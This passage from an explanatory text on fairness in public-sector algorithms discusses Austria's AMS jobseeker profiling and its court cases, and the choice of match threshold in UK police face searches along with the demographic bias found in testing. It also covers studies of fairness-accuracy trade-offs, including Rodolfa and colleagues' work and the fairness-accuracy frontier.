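Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) were the first to test this assumption, in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*. They applied a reconstruction of the model to people who had been unemployed between 2014 and 2017. They then compared people who had joined one of four expensive programmes with similar people who had not, following them for up to five years. The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the Austrian trade union federation paid for the study.

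All four programmes helped people in both the middle and low groups. Wage subsidies for employers and temporary jobs in social enterprises had clearly larger effects in the low group. Training raised employment by more percentage points in the middle group, but by a larger proportion in the low group, where fewer people would otherwise have found work. Grants for course fees raised employment by about the same number of points in both groups. Eppel and colleagues concluded that shifting all this support to the middle group would probably not have made it more effective or efficient. Training was the only programme where the shift might have brought some gain, but people in the low group would have been worse off.

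They suggest that AMS may have been misled by looking at how many people had jobs after a programme. Middle-group participants did much better by that measure, but they would also have done better without the programme. Predicting who will find work is a poor guide to whom a course will help, just as a defendant's risk of reoffending is a poor guide to what bail conditions will achieve. The designers of the liver score avoided this mistake by predicting outcomes both with and without treatment, whereas AMS only predicted outcomes without the programme.

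### The Austrian litigation

AMS planned to make the model compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned its use from that date unless AMS could show a suitable legal basis. The authority argued that no law specifically allowed AMS to profile jobseekers in this way. It also believed that the system breached Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. AMS replied that its advisers made the final decision.

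The Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS in December 2020, and the authority appealed. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's supreme administrative court, held that the law on the employment service provided an adequate basis for using jobseekers' data, including health data, to estimate their chances. But it overturned the earlier judgment on Article 22.

Two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else's final choice depends heavily on it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this to AMS. It held that giving advisers the formal right to decide was not enough, and that the lower court had to find out how much the score would actually influence them. If its influence was decisive, AMS would need a law that specifically permitted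 such decisions, and the employment service law did not.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* sets out the reasons. Advisers had to interview each person first, could see why the model had placed the person in a particular group, and were authorised to change the group. The system could not overwrite their changes, and managers monitored whether advisers were accepting its results routinely. AMS had also trained advisers to consider motivation, debts, housing and other factors the model left out. These safeguards are considerable, and a British liver doctor had no comparable power over the TBS. But they mainly show how AMS meant its staff to use the score. The compulsory version never began, so nobody could observe how often busy advisers would have disagreed with the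 score.

The judgment also describes milder limits on the low group than Eppel and colleagues' study does. The court found that people in this group could use 90% to 95% of support measures and would be excluded only from expensive specialist training. The study describes a plan to reserve four costly kinds of support largely for the middle group. Both accounts could be partly right, since a small share of the measures can account for a large share of the spending.

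The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). AMS won the case, but it had already deleted the system and its data in the autumn of 2020 to comply with the ban, losing work worth about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that AMS would not revive the project and that a new version would probably use AI instead of regression, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. The case settled a question about data protection but did not decide whether subtracting points for being a woman, or counting care duties only for women, was sex discrimination.

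### Maximising, priority and equal chances

The dispute over each scheme is partly about facts and partly about what an agency owes to the people who need its help. An agency that maximises total benefit gives each liver or support place to whoever would gain most from it. An agency that gives priority to the worst off puts more weight on benefits to people in worse positions, and in the strictest version it helps the worst-off person first, however much others lose as a result. An agency that gives equal chances holds a lottery among everyone with a reasonable claim. The three rules can be tested on the invented liver patients in the table above, assuming only one liver is available.

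A rule that maximised total years of life would give the liver to the 28-year-old, who would gain 30 years. The UK rule also maximises years of life but counts only the next five, so it gives the liver to the 66-year-old, which loses 20.5 years of life over the long term. Its designers chose the five-year limit because they lacked long-term data, not on ethical grounds.

Priority to the worst off also gives two answers: the 66-year-old if "worst off" means closest to death, and the 28-year-old if it means having had the least life. Without a transplant, she would die at about 34 and the others at 50 and 66. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* explains that most countries' liver rules take the first view and treat the sickest patients first, and notes that doctors may then give a scarce liver to someone too ill to survive long after the operation. A rule that gives urgency extra weight,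 but not absolute priority, can avoid this. In the example, it would prefer the 66-year-old to the 28-year-old only if each year for the older patient counted more than about 3.2 times as much as a year for the younger one (30 / 9.5).

The TBS depends mostly on survival without a transplant, so it works much more like the first kind of priority rule than its name suggests. That principle is respectable, and the equalised death rates are its expected result. But the health service presented the score as a way to gain the most life, which obscured the principle and kept patients from debating it properly.

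A lottery would give each of the three patients a one-in-three chance and save 19.2 years on average, compared with 30 for the best choice. It treats them equally, since each has only one life to lose, but it ignores that the 28-year-old can probably wait for another liver and the 66-year-old cannot. The argument for treating urgent patients first is much stronger if those who wait will eventually have their turn. If Trivedi is right about patients under 45, many of them will not, because older patients who are closer to death will keep joining the list. A lottery makes more sense between patients whose scores differ by less than the likely error in the prediction, because a strict ranking would treat an uncertain difference as certain.

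None of the rules takes into account why a patient is ill. Trivedi's patients found the age bias especially unfair because younger people had often been born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through drinking or other habits. Narayanan and colleagues observe that no committee would want to set the penalty for drinking, whereas years of life are easy to add up. They think maximising years of life has become the default in medicine because it can be calculated, without the public choosing it. They would accept the rule if it came from a democratic process.

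The job support example has 100 people in each of AMS's three groups. The figures are invented, but the differences between the middle and low groups follow the pattern that Eppel and colleagues found.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of work without support | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| Increase from a wage subsidy, in percentage points | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Increase from training, in percentage points | 3 | 8 | 5 |

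The next table shows how many more people would find work if AMS had 100 places in each programme.

| Rule | 100 wage subsidies | 100 training places |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 12 (low group) | 8 (middle group) |
| Priority to the worst off | 12 (low group) | 5 (low group) |
| Equal chances | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| AMS's plan | 10 (middle group) | 8 (middle group) |

With wage subsidies, maximising employment and giving priority to those in most need lead to the same choice, and AMS's plan fails by both standards. It would put fewer people in work and give the help to those who needed it less. With training, the two aims conflict. Giving priority to the low group would produce five jobs instead of eight, and is right only if a job for someone in that group is worth at least 1.6 times as much as one for someone in the middle group. That weight is not absurd for a person who might otherwise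 be out of work for years.

Giving everyone an equal chance produces a lower total than maximising in both programmes, because a third of the places go to people who would mostly find work anyway. One advantage in the Austrian case is that a lottery requires no prediction, so past employers' treatment of women cannot affect who receives help. A lottery among only the middle and low groups would be more efficient, but excluding the high group would again require the score.

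Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, study a compromise between ranking people and treating everyone alike. Under a strict ranking, an agency serves one group completely before it moves to the next, and draws lots within the group where the places run out. Under weighted shares, each group receives a fixed proportion of the places. If group i has nᵢ members and weight wᵢ, and there are B places, each member's chance is

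Pᵢ = wᵢB / (nᵢ × the sum of all the weights), up to a maximum of 1.

A smaller budget affects the two methods very differently. If AMS has 150 training places and ranks the middle group before the low group, everyone in the middle group gets a place and people in the low group have a 50% chance. A cut to 100 places leaves the middle group unaffected but gives the low group no places. If AMS instead gave 60% of places to the middle group and 40% to the low group, the same cut would reduce the middle group's chance from 90% to 60% and the low group's from 60% to 40%. With 100 places, training would put 6.8 more people in work under the shares, compared with 8 under the ranking, so keeping a 40% chance of training for the low group would mean about one fewer person in work.

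## The match threshold in UK police face searches

British police chiefs changed the match threshold while forces were already using the system, whereas AMS fixed the boundaries between its groups before its scheme began. In September 2024 the police chiefs learned from tests that the software for searching the national store of custody photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but lowered it again about a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

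### How a search returns candidates

A search begins with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that may come from a security camera, a doorbell, a phone or social media. Police compare it with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, which are photographs of people detained at police stations. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

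The software scores each custody image for similarity to the probe and lists the highest-scoring images. Two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the score threshold, limit the list. A trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe by eye. If one appears to match, the operator passes it to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

Each product scores similarity on its own scale. Unlike the risk scores in earlier cases, these scores are not probabilities, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person. Parliament's research office, POST, reports that some live systems, which scan passers-by, use a threshold of 0.6. That threshold is not necessarily less strict than 0.8 in a database search that uses different software.

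Two rates describe how well a search works at a given threshold:

correct match rate = searches that return the right person / searches for people who are in the database

false positive rate = searches that return anyone / searches for people who are not in the database.

The correct match rate is a form of recall. A higher threshold lowers both rates.

A false match harms the person in the database who happens to look like the unknown person in the probe, and who may become a suspect in a crime they did not commit. The person in the probe is not harmed and, if an offender, may benefit. Someone without a criminal record can also be falsely matched. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* describes how the database still contains images of people who were never charged, despite a 2012 High Court ruling against this. Black people are disproportionately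 exposed to false matches because they account for about 10% of arrests in the figures that the government's testers used, but only 4% of the population of England and Wales.

### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national centre for measurement, to test the software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest police cadets. They searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 of each sex for Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer's own picture was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

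Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and did almost equally well for every group, so the differences appear only when a threshold determines which faces are similar enough to report. The table shows the share of searches that returned the right person, followed by false positive rates for all volunteers and for particular groups.

| Threshold | Correct matches | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
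|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the gap between white volunteers and the other two groups was far too large to be due to chance. The rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. News reports often quote this ratio, but it is imprecise because the white rates at this threshold are based on very few false matches. The average for Black volunteers also hides a large difference between the sexes, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. The rate for Asian men was 5.3%. People aged 21 to 29 had a rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

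At a threshold of 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but another inequality appeared. The software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones, including 83.0% of the Black men. A missed match may help a guilty person, but it hurts the victim waiting for an arrest, and police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people.

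The middle setting of 0.85 looks like the best compromise. At that setting, the software found 96.9% of white and 96.8% of Black volunteers, with few false positives for any group. The laboratory considered the remaining differences in false positives too small to test for significance, so its results do not show that the groups fare equally. A false positive rate of 0.2% amounts to about eight searches.

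The figures also come from a much easier task than the real one. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while police often have a blurred face at an angle. The real database is about 100 times as large, so a search has many more chances of finding a lookalike. If every further 180,000 images carried the same independent 0.2% chance of a false match, the chance over the whole database would be

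1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The true figure could differ considerably, because some faces resemble many others and some resemble almost nobody. The balance between groups would also change, because the national database probably contains far more white men than Black women, which gives a white suspect more potential lookalikes than the test did. The software does treat groups differently, as the test shows, but the test's exact ratios may not hold in police use.

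### Which people end up on the lists

The laboratory also examined whose faces the software wrongly returned. Most false candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the probe image, so each group's share of them depends partly on whom police are looking for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates and white men 4%. The laboratory then recalculated these shares as if the searches followed the pattern of recent arrests.

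| Group | Share of searches, following arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the choice of probes can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This holds for the totals, since white men went from the smallest group of wrong candidates to the largest. But Asian men would still make up more than a quarter of the wrong candidates even if only one search in fourteen was for an Asian man.

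### The threshold change of 2024

The public learned of the test in December 2025, but police chiefs had known of the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. After the laboratory's warning in September 2024, the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the order the following month.

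Neither the council nor the Home Office will say what threshold police now use, but a Home Office statement strongly suggests that it is about 0.8 or lower. The department says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reached 99%. The Home Office also says the bias arises in "a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances appear to include the setting that police normally use.

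The data regulator, the ICO, was not aware of the bias either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that the Home Office and police had not mentioned the bias earlier, despite their regular contact with the regulator.

### Potential matches and true leads

It is easy to read the fall from 56% to 14% as the loss of three-quarters of the leads. But a search counts as producing a potential match if it returns anybody, including a stranger. Leaving aside lists that contain both, the share of searches that return someone is

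m × correct match rate + (1 − m) × false positive rate,

where m is the share of searches for people who are actually in the database. Raising the threshold reduces both parts of the sum, and the police figures show only the total.

Two hypothetical cases fit those figures. Suppose that of every 100 searches at the lower threshold, 15 returned the right person and 41 returned only strangers. If the higher threshold kept 14 of the right people and no strangers, police lost one true lead and were spared 41 false ones. Suppose instead that 40 searches had returned the right person and 16 only strangers. If the higher threshold again kept 14 of the right people and no strangers, police lost 26 true leads, and their complaint was justified.

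The laboratory's results point towards the first case, because raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred. The loss would be greater with poor images, since a blurred picture of the right person also gets a lower score.

The police could have run probe images from solved cases at both thresholds to see how many known offenders the higher one missed. A count of potential matches does not measure this, and a less accurate system will often produce a higher count.

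### The arguments over the reversal

Police defend the lower threshold by pointing to the value of good matches. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), a South Wales Police study found that identifying someone typically takes minutes with a face search and about fourteen days without one. The technology also helped officers there arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours after he attacked a woman he had followed off a bus. In its documents, the council acknowledges that the higher threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but says that it badly damaged operational effectiveness.

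Police also argue that a false candidate does little harm if an operator rejects it, so a long list that includes the offender is better than a short one that misses him. By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

The laboratory's rates show why a force that cares only about the total might choose the lower threshold. Suppose it runs 1,000 searches with the same mix of sex and ethnicity as arrests, and 300 of the people sought are in the database. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose about five correct identifications, more than four of them of white suspects. It would also avoid about four searches that returned only strangers, nearly all of them for Asian or Black suspects. If the force considers a missed suspect at least as bad as a false list, it will keep 0.80, and almost all of the harm from the extra false lists will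 fall on people who look like Asian and Black suspects. The full database would produce more false lists at both thresholds, which probably strengthens the case for the higher one.

Critics doubt that the human check works as well as police assume. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the arrest of a man named Choudhury after the software flagged him as a possible suspect. Thames Valley Police later wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force still denied racial profiling, on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves before arresting him. Their comparison was not independent of the software's mistake, because a search of 19 million images picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect, and officers are most likely to confuse those same people with the suspect.

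The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weak evidence, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Fussey added that false matches waste police time and harm the people matched.

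Both sides have a point about the drawbacks, but the police could have measured what they would lose and apparently decided without doing so. A threshold of 0.85 may also have been a better option than either extreme. On the laboratory's images, it removed more than nine-tenths of the false positives at 0.80 and kept over 98% of the correct matches.

### What the equality duty requires

When police choose a match threshold, the public sector equality duty requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The Court of Appeal explained how the duty applies to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020).

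Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged in court the use of cameras in Cardiff that scanned faces in public places and compared them with a police watchlist. The court held that the police force had breached his right to privacy because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. It also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate.

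On equality, the court held that South Wales Police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer withheld its training data as commercially confidential. The court understood why, but held that the force still had to satisfy itself about bias and could not delegate this duty. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not think this was enough, because people also make mistakes, and checking individual matches does not reveal whether the software favours one group.

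The force broke the law by failing to investigate whether the software was biased. The judges did not find that it was, and had no clear evidence of bias. Under the duty, a public body must therefore look for unequal effects before it adopts a system and keep looking while it uses it, then consider the results seriously and with an open mind.

The public sector equality duty does not require equal error rates or any particular threshold, because it governs only how a public body reaches its decisions. Bridges won a declaration that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, but the judgment did not ban facial recognition. A body that gives equality due regard may choose a less equal option, although it can still lose a separate claim for indirect discrimination if it cannot justify the result.

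The police chiefs had a test in 2024, so they did not repeat South Wales Police's mistake. But a body that knows about a disparity has more to consider than one that has found none. To defend the reversal, the chiefs would need to show that they had thought about who would bear the extra false matches, how reliably operators would catch them, and whether a middle setting would preserve most of the leads. The council's documents mention both the bias and the loss of effectiveness, so somebody compared the two. A legal challenge would probably depend on how rigorous that comparison was.

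The Home Office relies on human review here as well. Relying on it is more reasonable after testing the software than instead of testing it, but the laboratory did not study the operators' work. The defence would be much stronger with evidence that operators reject false candidates equally well for every group. The judgment is also a problem for the DWP, which cites human review of its advances model but has not tested that model by sex or ethnic group.

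### The inspection of November 2026

When the government published the laboratory's results, it asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, to examine these searches. The inspectorate's task included finding out whether the bias had affected anyone, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. Earlier, in 2025, the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

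Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), based on a report in *The Guardian*, summarises the findings that the inspectorate published on 11 November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but did not always make enough enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made the results less reliable. The inspectors confirmed that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

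These findings weaken the main defence of the lower threshold. The police had accepted more false candidates because they expected trained people to remove them, but the inspectors found that some of those people did not understand what the results meant. Forces also do not always record their searches, so a person may become a suspect without any record of why. Nobody can reliably count how often this happens.

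*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports from the inspection that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is 15% more searches than the 252,798 POST counted for 2024. The 74% share is well above the 56% that caused no complaints in 2024, and more than five times the 14% that did cause complaints. Poorer images or different kinds of cases may explain part of the change, but police are very unlikely to be using the higher threshold of September 2024.

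Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that police remained committed to using the searches ethically and proportionately.

### The replacement software and the planned law

By December 2025 the government had bought a new algorithm to address the bias and planned to try it in police work early in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces will be able to introduce the algorithm "from next year", so the old software has stayed in use longer than expected.

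The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as highly accurate and without bias. A year earlier, it said more cautiously that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old software also had settings at which the laboratory found no significant variation in false positives, but police chiefs abandoned a higher threshold because it returned too few candidates. If they lower the threshold on the new software for the same reason, the test result may no longer apply. A better algorithm should reduce this trade-off because it can separate true matches from lookalikes more clearly, but someone will still have to choose a threshold.

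The government also plans a law on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. It would require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and would create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. A code of practice would set detailed standards. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will cover other public bodies as well as the police. The inspectorate had found that legislation had not kept pace with the technology and that forces struggled to understand the legal basis for their searches.

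Compulsory testing would not have prevented the reversal of 2024, because the chiefs had the results when they made it. A watchdog with power over thresholds might have prevented it, but it is unclear whether the new body will have that power. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and staff. Webster expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when the statement appeared on 17 November.

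## Four public-policy projects that measured the cost of equal treatment

The British police chiefs abandoned a fairer threshold without measuring how many correct matches they would have lost by keeping it. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured the equivalent loss in four programmes that choose a limited number of cases for help. They gave each group its own threshold to make recall roughly equal across groups. Precision, the share of chosen cases that were correct, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

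### The projects

Three of the projects came from work with government agencies. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental-health support to people who had left jail and were likely to go back, and its staff could approach 500 people in four months. San José, California, has about 4,500 apartment blocks and similar buildings, too many to inspect every year. El Salvador's education ministry could afford to support only some of the pupils likely to drop out, so the researchers looked for the 10,000 pupils at highest risk among about 300,000 in the state of San Salvador.

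Because the agencies' data were confidential, the researchers added a public dataset so that others could repeat the work. It came from DonorsChoose, an American charity whose website lets teachers ask the public to pay for classroom supplies. The researchers assumed a hypothetical service that could advise on 1,000 struggling appeals in two months. DonorsChoose was not a partner in the project.

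| Project | Label | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | New jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| San José | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Buildings in richer and poorer areas |
| El Salvador | Pupil does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Pupils old for their grade and others |
| DonorsChoose | Appeal not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 | Schools with more and fewer poor pupils |

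Precision is the proxy for aggregate utility here because it is the share of places that go to cases with the label. The models were about twice as precise as random selection in three projects and more than four times as precise in Johnson County. The fairness measure is equal recall, so pupils who will drop out should be equally likely to get a place whether or not they are old for their grade.

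Without a correction, recall was unequal in every project. In Johnson County, white people who would return to jail were 50% more likely to be chosen than non-white people who would return. In El Salvador, the disparity was as high as 250%. All the models the researchers first tried in Johnson County had significant disparities, so picking the least biased one would not have solved the problem.

### How separate thresholds work

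Suppose a county has 500 places and two groups, each with 600 people who will return to jail. Under a single threshold, group A gets 300 places and group B gets 200. The county then raises the threshold for A until 60 people lose their places, and lowers it for B until 60 more people get one. All 120 have scores close to the old threshold, so about half of them will return to jail, 32 from group A and 28 from group B.

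| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold: places | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Chosen people who would return to jail | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Recall | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Separate thresholds: places | 240 | 260 | 500 |
| Chosen people who would return to jail | 148 | 148 | 296 |
| Recall | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |

Equal recall costs the programme four correct choices, and precision falls from 60% to 59.2%. In general,

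loss of precision = m × (p_A − p_B) / k,

where k is the number of places, m is the number that move from A to B, p_A is the share of true labels among people who lose a place, and p_B is the share among people who gain one. The number that must move is

m = (recall in A − recall in B) / (p_A / N_A + p_B / N_B),

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of people in each group whose label is true.

Precision falls further if the model is poor at finding the remaining people in group B who will return to jail. Suppose only 20% of those just below the old threshold will return, compared with 55% of the people in group A who lose places. The county then has to move 80 places from A to B, which loses 44 correct choices in A and gains 16 in B. Precision falls by 5.6 points.

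### Testing on later data

An agency cannot calculate recall for the people it is choosing now, because it does not yet know their outcomes. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore trained models on one period and used the next to select a model and find how many places each group needed for equal recall. They then retrained the model and applied the same division of places to a later period. They repeated the test on five later periods in El Salvador, nine in San José and ten in each of the other projects.

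The correction greatly reduced the disparities on this later data. In Johnson County, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and it became nearly equal after the correction. The results for Hispanic people, about 11% of the population studied, also improved but varied more. A difference of one percentage point in precision amounts to at most five people on a list of 500, or 100 pupils on a list of 10,000.

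More elaborate methods did no better. The researchers tried choosing the best model for each racial group and combining the results, but this was less reliable for Hispanic people, probably because a model can look good by chance in a small group. They also tried a method that builds the fairness requirement into training. When they took the 500 highest scores, recall was no more equal than with an ordinary model, because the method was not designed for a fixed number of places.

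### Why the cost was small

A drop of one point is at most about 2% of the correct choices in these projects, far less than the estimated 7% to 9% rise in violent crime when a Florida court equalises false positive rates or detention rates. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they did not test. First, when there are few places, the threshold is high and people who need help are common just above and just below it. A small shift in the thresholds therefore equalises recall, so m is small. Second, the models may have ranked each group about equally well near the threshold, which would make p_A and p_B similar.

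The programmes had few places. San José could inspect about 11% of its buildings and El Salvador could help about 3% of pupils, while the Florida calculation assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants. But when the researchers varied the number of places in Johnson County, the correction had almost no effect on precision at any number they tried. Scarcity may therefore matter less than the researchers suppose, at least within that range.

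*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same county, adds support for the other reason. The model was about equally accurate for each racial group near the top of the ranking, but less accurate for Black people further down. If the county expanded the programme far enough, equal recall could require giving up more aggregate utility.

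### What the four projects leave open

All four programmes offer help, though a safety inspection may also burden the landlord. The results may not apply to bail or fraud investigation, where false positives matter more. Equal recall also leaves other measures unequal. In the worked example, the single threshold gave 60% precision in both groups, while separate thresholds gave 61.7% in A and 56.9% in B. The study also corrected for one characteristic at a time, so it cannot show what happened to Black women or to poor pupils who were old for their grade.

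The results assume that the labels are accurate. Like the arrests in Oakland, jail bookings depend partly on where police patrol, so equal recall for bookings may not mean equal recall for illness. Similarly, San José learns of many violations only when an inspector visits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops statistical methods for data in which outcomes are known only for some cases.

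Even an accurate label may not identify the people a programme would help most. Johnson County tested this in a randomised trial that began in May 2019. Each month, staff tried to contact 100 people, 40 from a high-risk tier, 40 from a middle tier and 20 from a low tier, and the researchers compared them with similar people who received only the usual services. More than half of the highest-risk people in the comparison group went back to jail within a year, and outreach helped that tier most. The county therefore had evidence for prioritising high scores, while AMS had no such evidence when it planned to favour jobseekers with middling chances. The trial selected people by risk and not by race, so it did not test separate thresholds for racial groups.

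The statistical tests also give only limited evidence that precision did not fall. The p-values for the change in precision ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, so chance could easily explain the differences, but a test on five or ten periods can miss a real loss. The small size of the measured change is better evidence, and a test of whether the data rule out any loss large enough to matter would be better still.

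Later evidence is mixed. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) used benchmark datasets and allowed an algorithm to select 25% of people. When it required equalised odds, which is stricter than equal recall because false positive rates must also be equal, recall was between 24% and 26%, about the same as choosing at random. This result may be largely due to the method. Another method in the same comparison achieved 43.5% recall on the diabetes data with a gap between groups of only 0.9 percentage points, but it left a gap of 31.7 points on the COMPAS data.

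*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, argues that fairness and accuracy do not always conflict in practice. It cites work that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Whether a better algorithm is available depends partly on what the inputs reveal about each group. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes this with a "fairness-accuracy frontier". Every algorithm has two error rates, e_A for group A and e_B for group B. One algorithm beats another if neither error rate is higher, the gap |e_A − e_B| is no wider, and at least one of these three numbers is smaller. The frontier is the set of error-rate pairs that no available algorithm beats.

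If an agency's current algorithm is not on the frontier, it can become fairer without becoming less accurate for either group. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check whether such an improvement exists. The method uses part of the data to find a promising alternative and the rest to test whether it is better on every count, then repeats the process with different splits. The test starts by assuming that no such improvement exists, so a statistically significant result is evidence that one does. The researchers applied it to the American hospital score that predicted cost and found that large gains in fairness were possible with no loss of accuracy.

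Once an agency reaches the frontier, what it has to give up depends on whether the inputs are "group-skewed", meaning that one group has the lower error rate even under the algorithm that is best for the other group. An example from Liang and colleagues can be read as a medical test that is right for 75% of group A and 67% of group B, with half of each group ill. An algorithm without access to group membership can equalise the error rates only by ignoring the test and deciding at random, which raises both rates to 50%. With access, it can replace a third of group A's results with coin tosses, which raises group A's error rate to group B's 33% but leaves group B no better off.

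*Algorithm Design* (2026, *Journal of Political Economy* version) concludes that lowering accuracy for both groups to increase fairness can be justified only when inputs are skewed in this way. Even then, it makes sense only to someone who values equality enough to accept the loss.

The hospital data are skewed. When Liang and colleagues predicted which patients would have more than six chronic conditions, even the algorithm that was most accurate for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of them, compared with 1.9% of white patients. This is compatible with the gains that Auerbach and colleagues found, because the hospital's own algorithm was well short of the frontier and could be made fairer, up to a point, without losing accuracy. In a second dataset, of diabetes patients, error rates were about 39% for both women and men, and there was almost no conflict between fairness and accuracy.

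### Levelling down

Replacing good test results with coin tosses is an extreme case of levelling down, the term Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* for harming one group without helping another. In their example, a system that screens for lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can flag more Black patients whose results are uncertain, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

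Designers may make the better-off group worse off without noticing. A program that searches for the most accurate way to close a gap will usually change decisions on uncertain cases in both groups, because those changes reduce accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits and found that both narrowed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's results. Standard reports often give only the size of the gap, so they don't show this drop.

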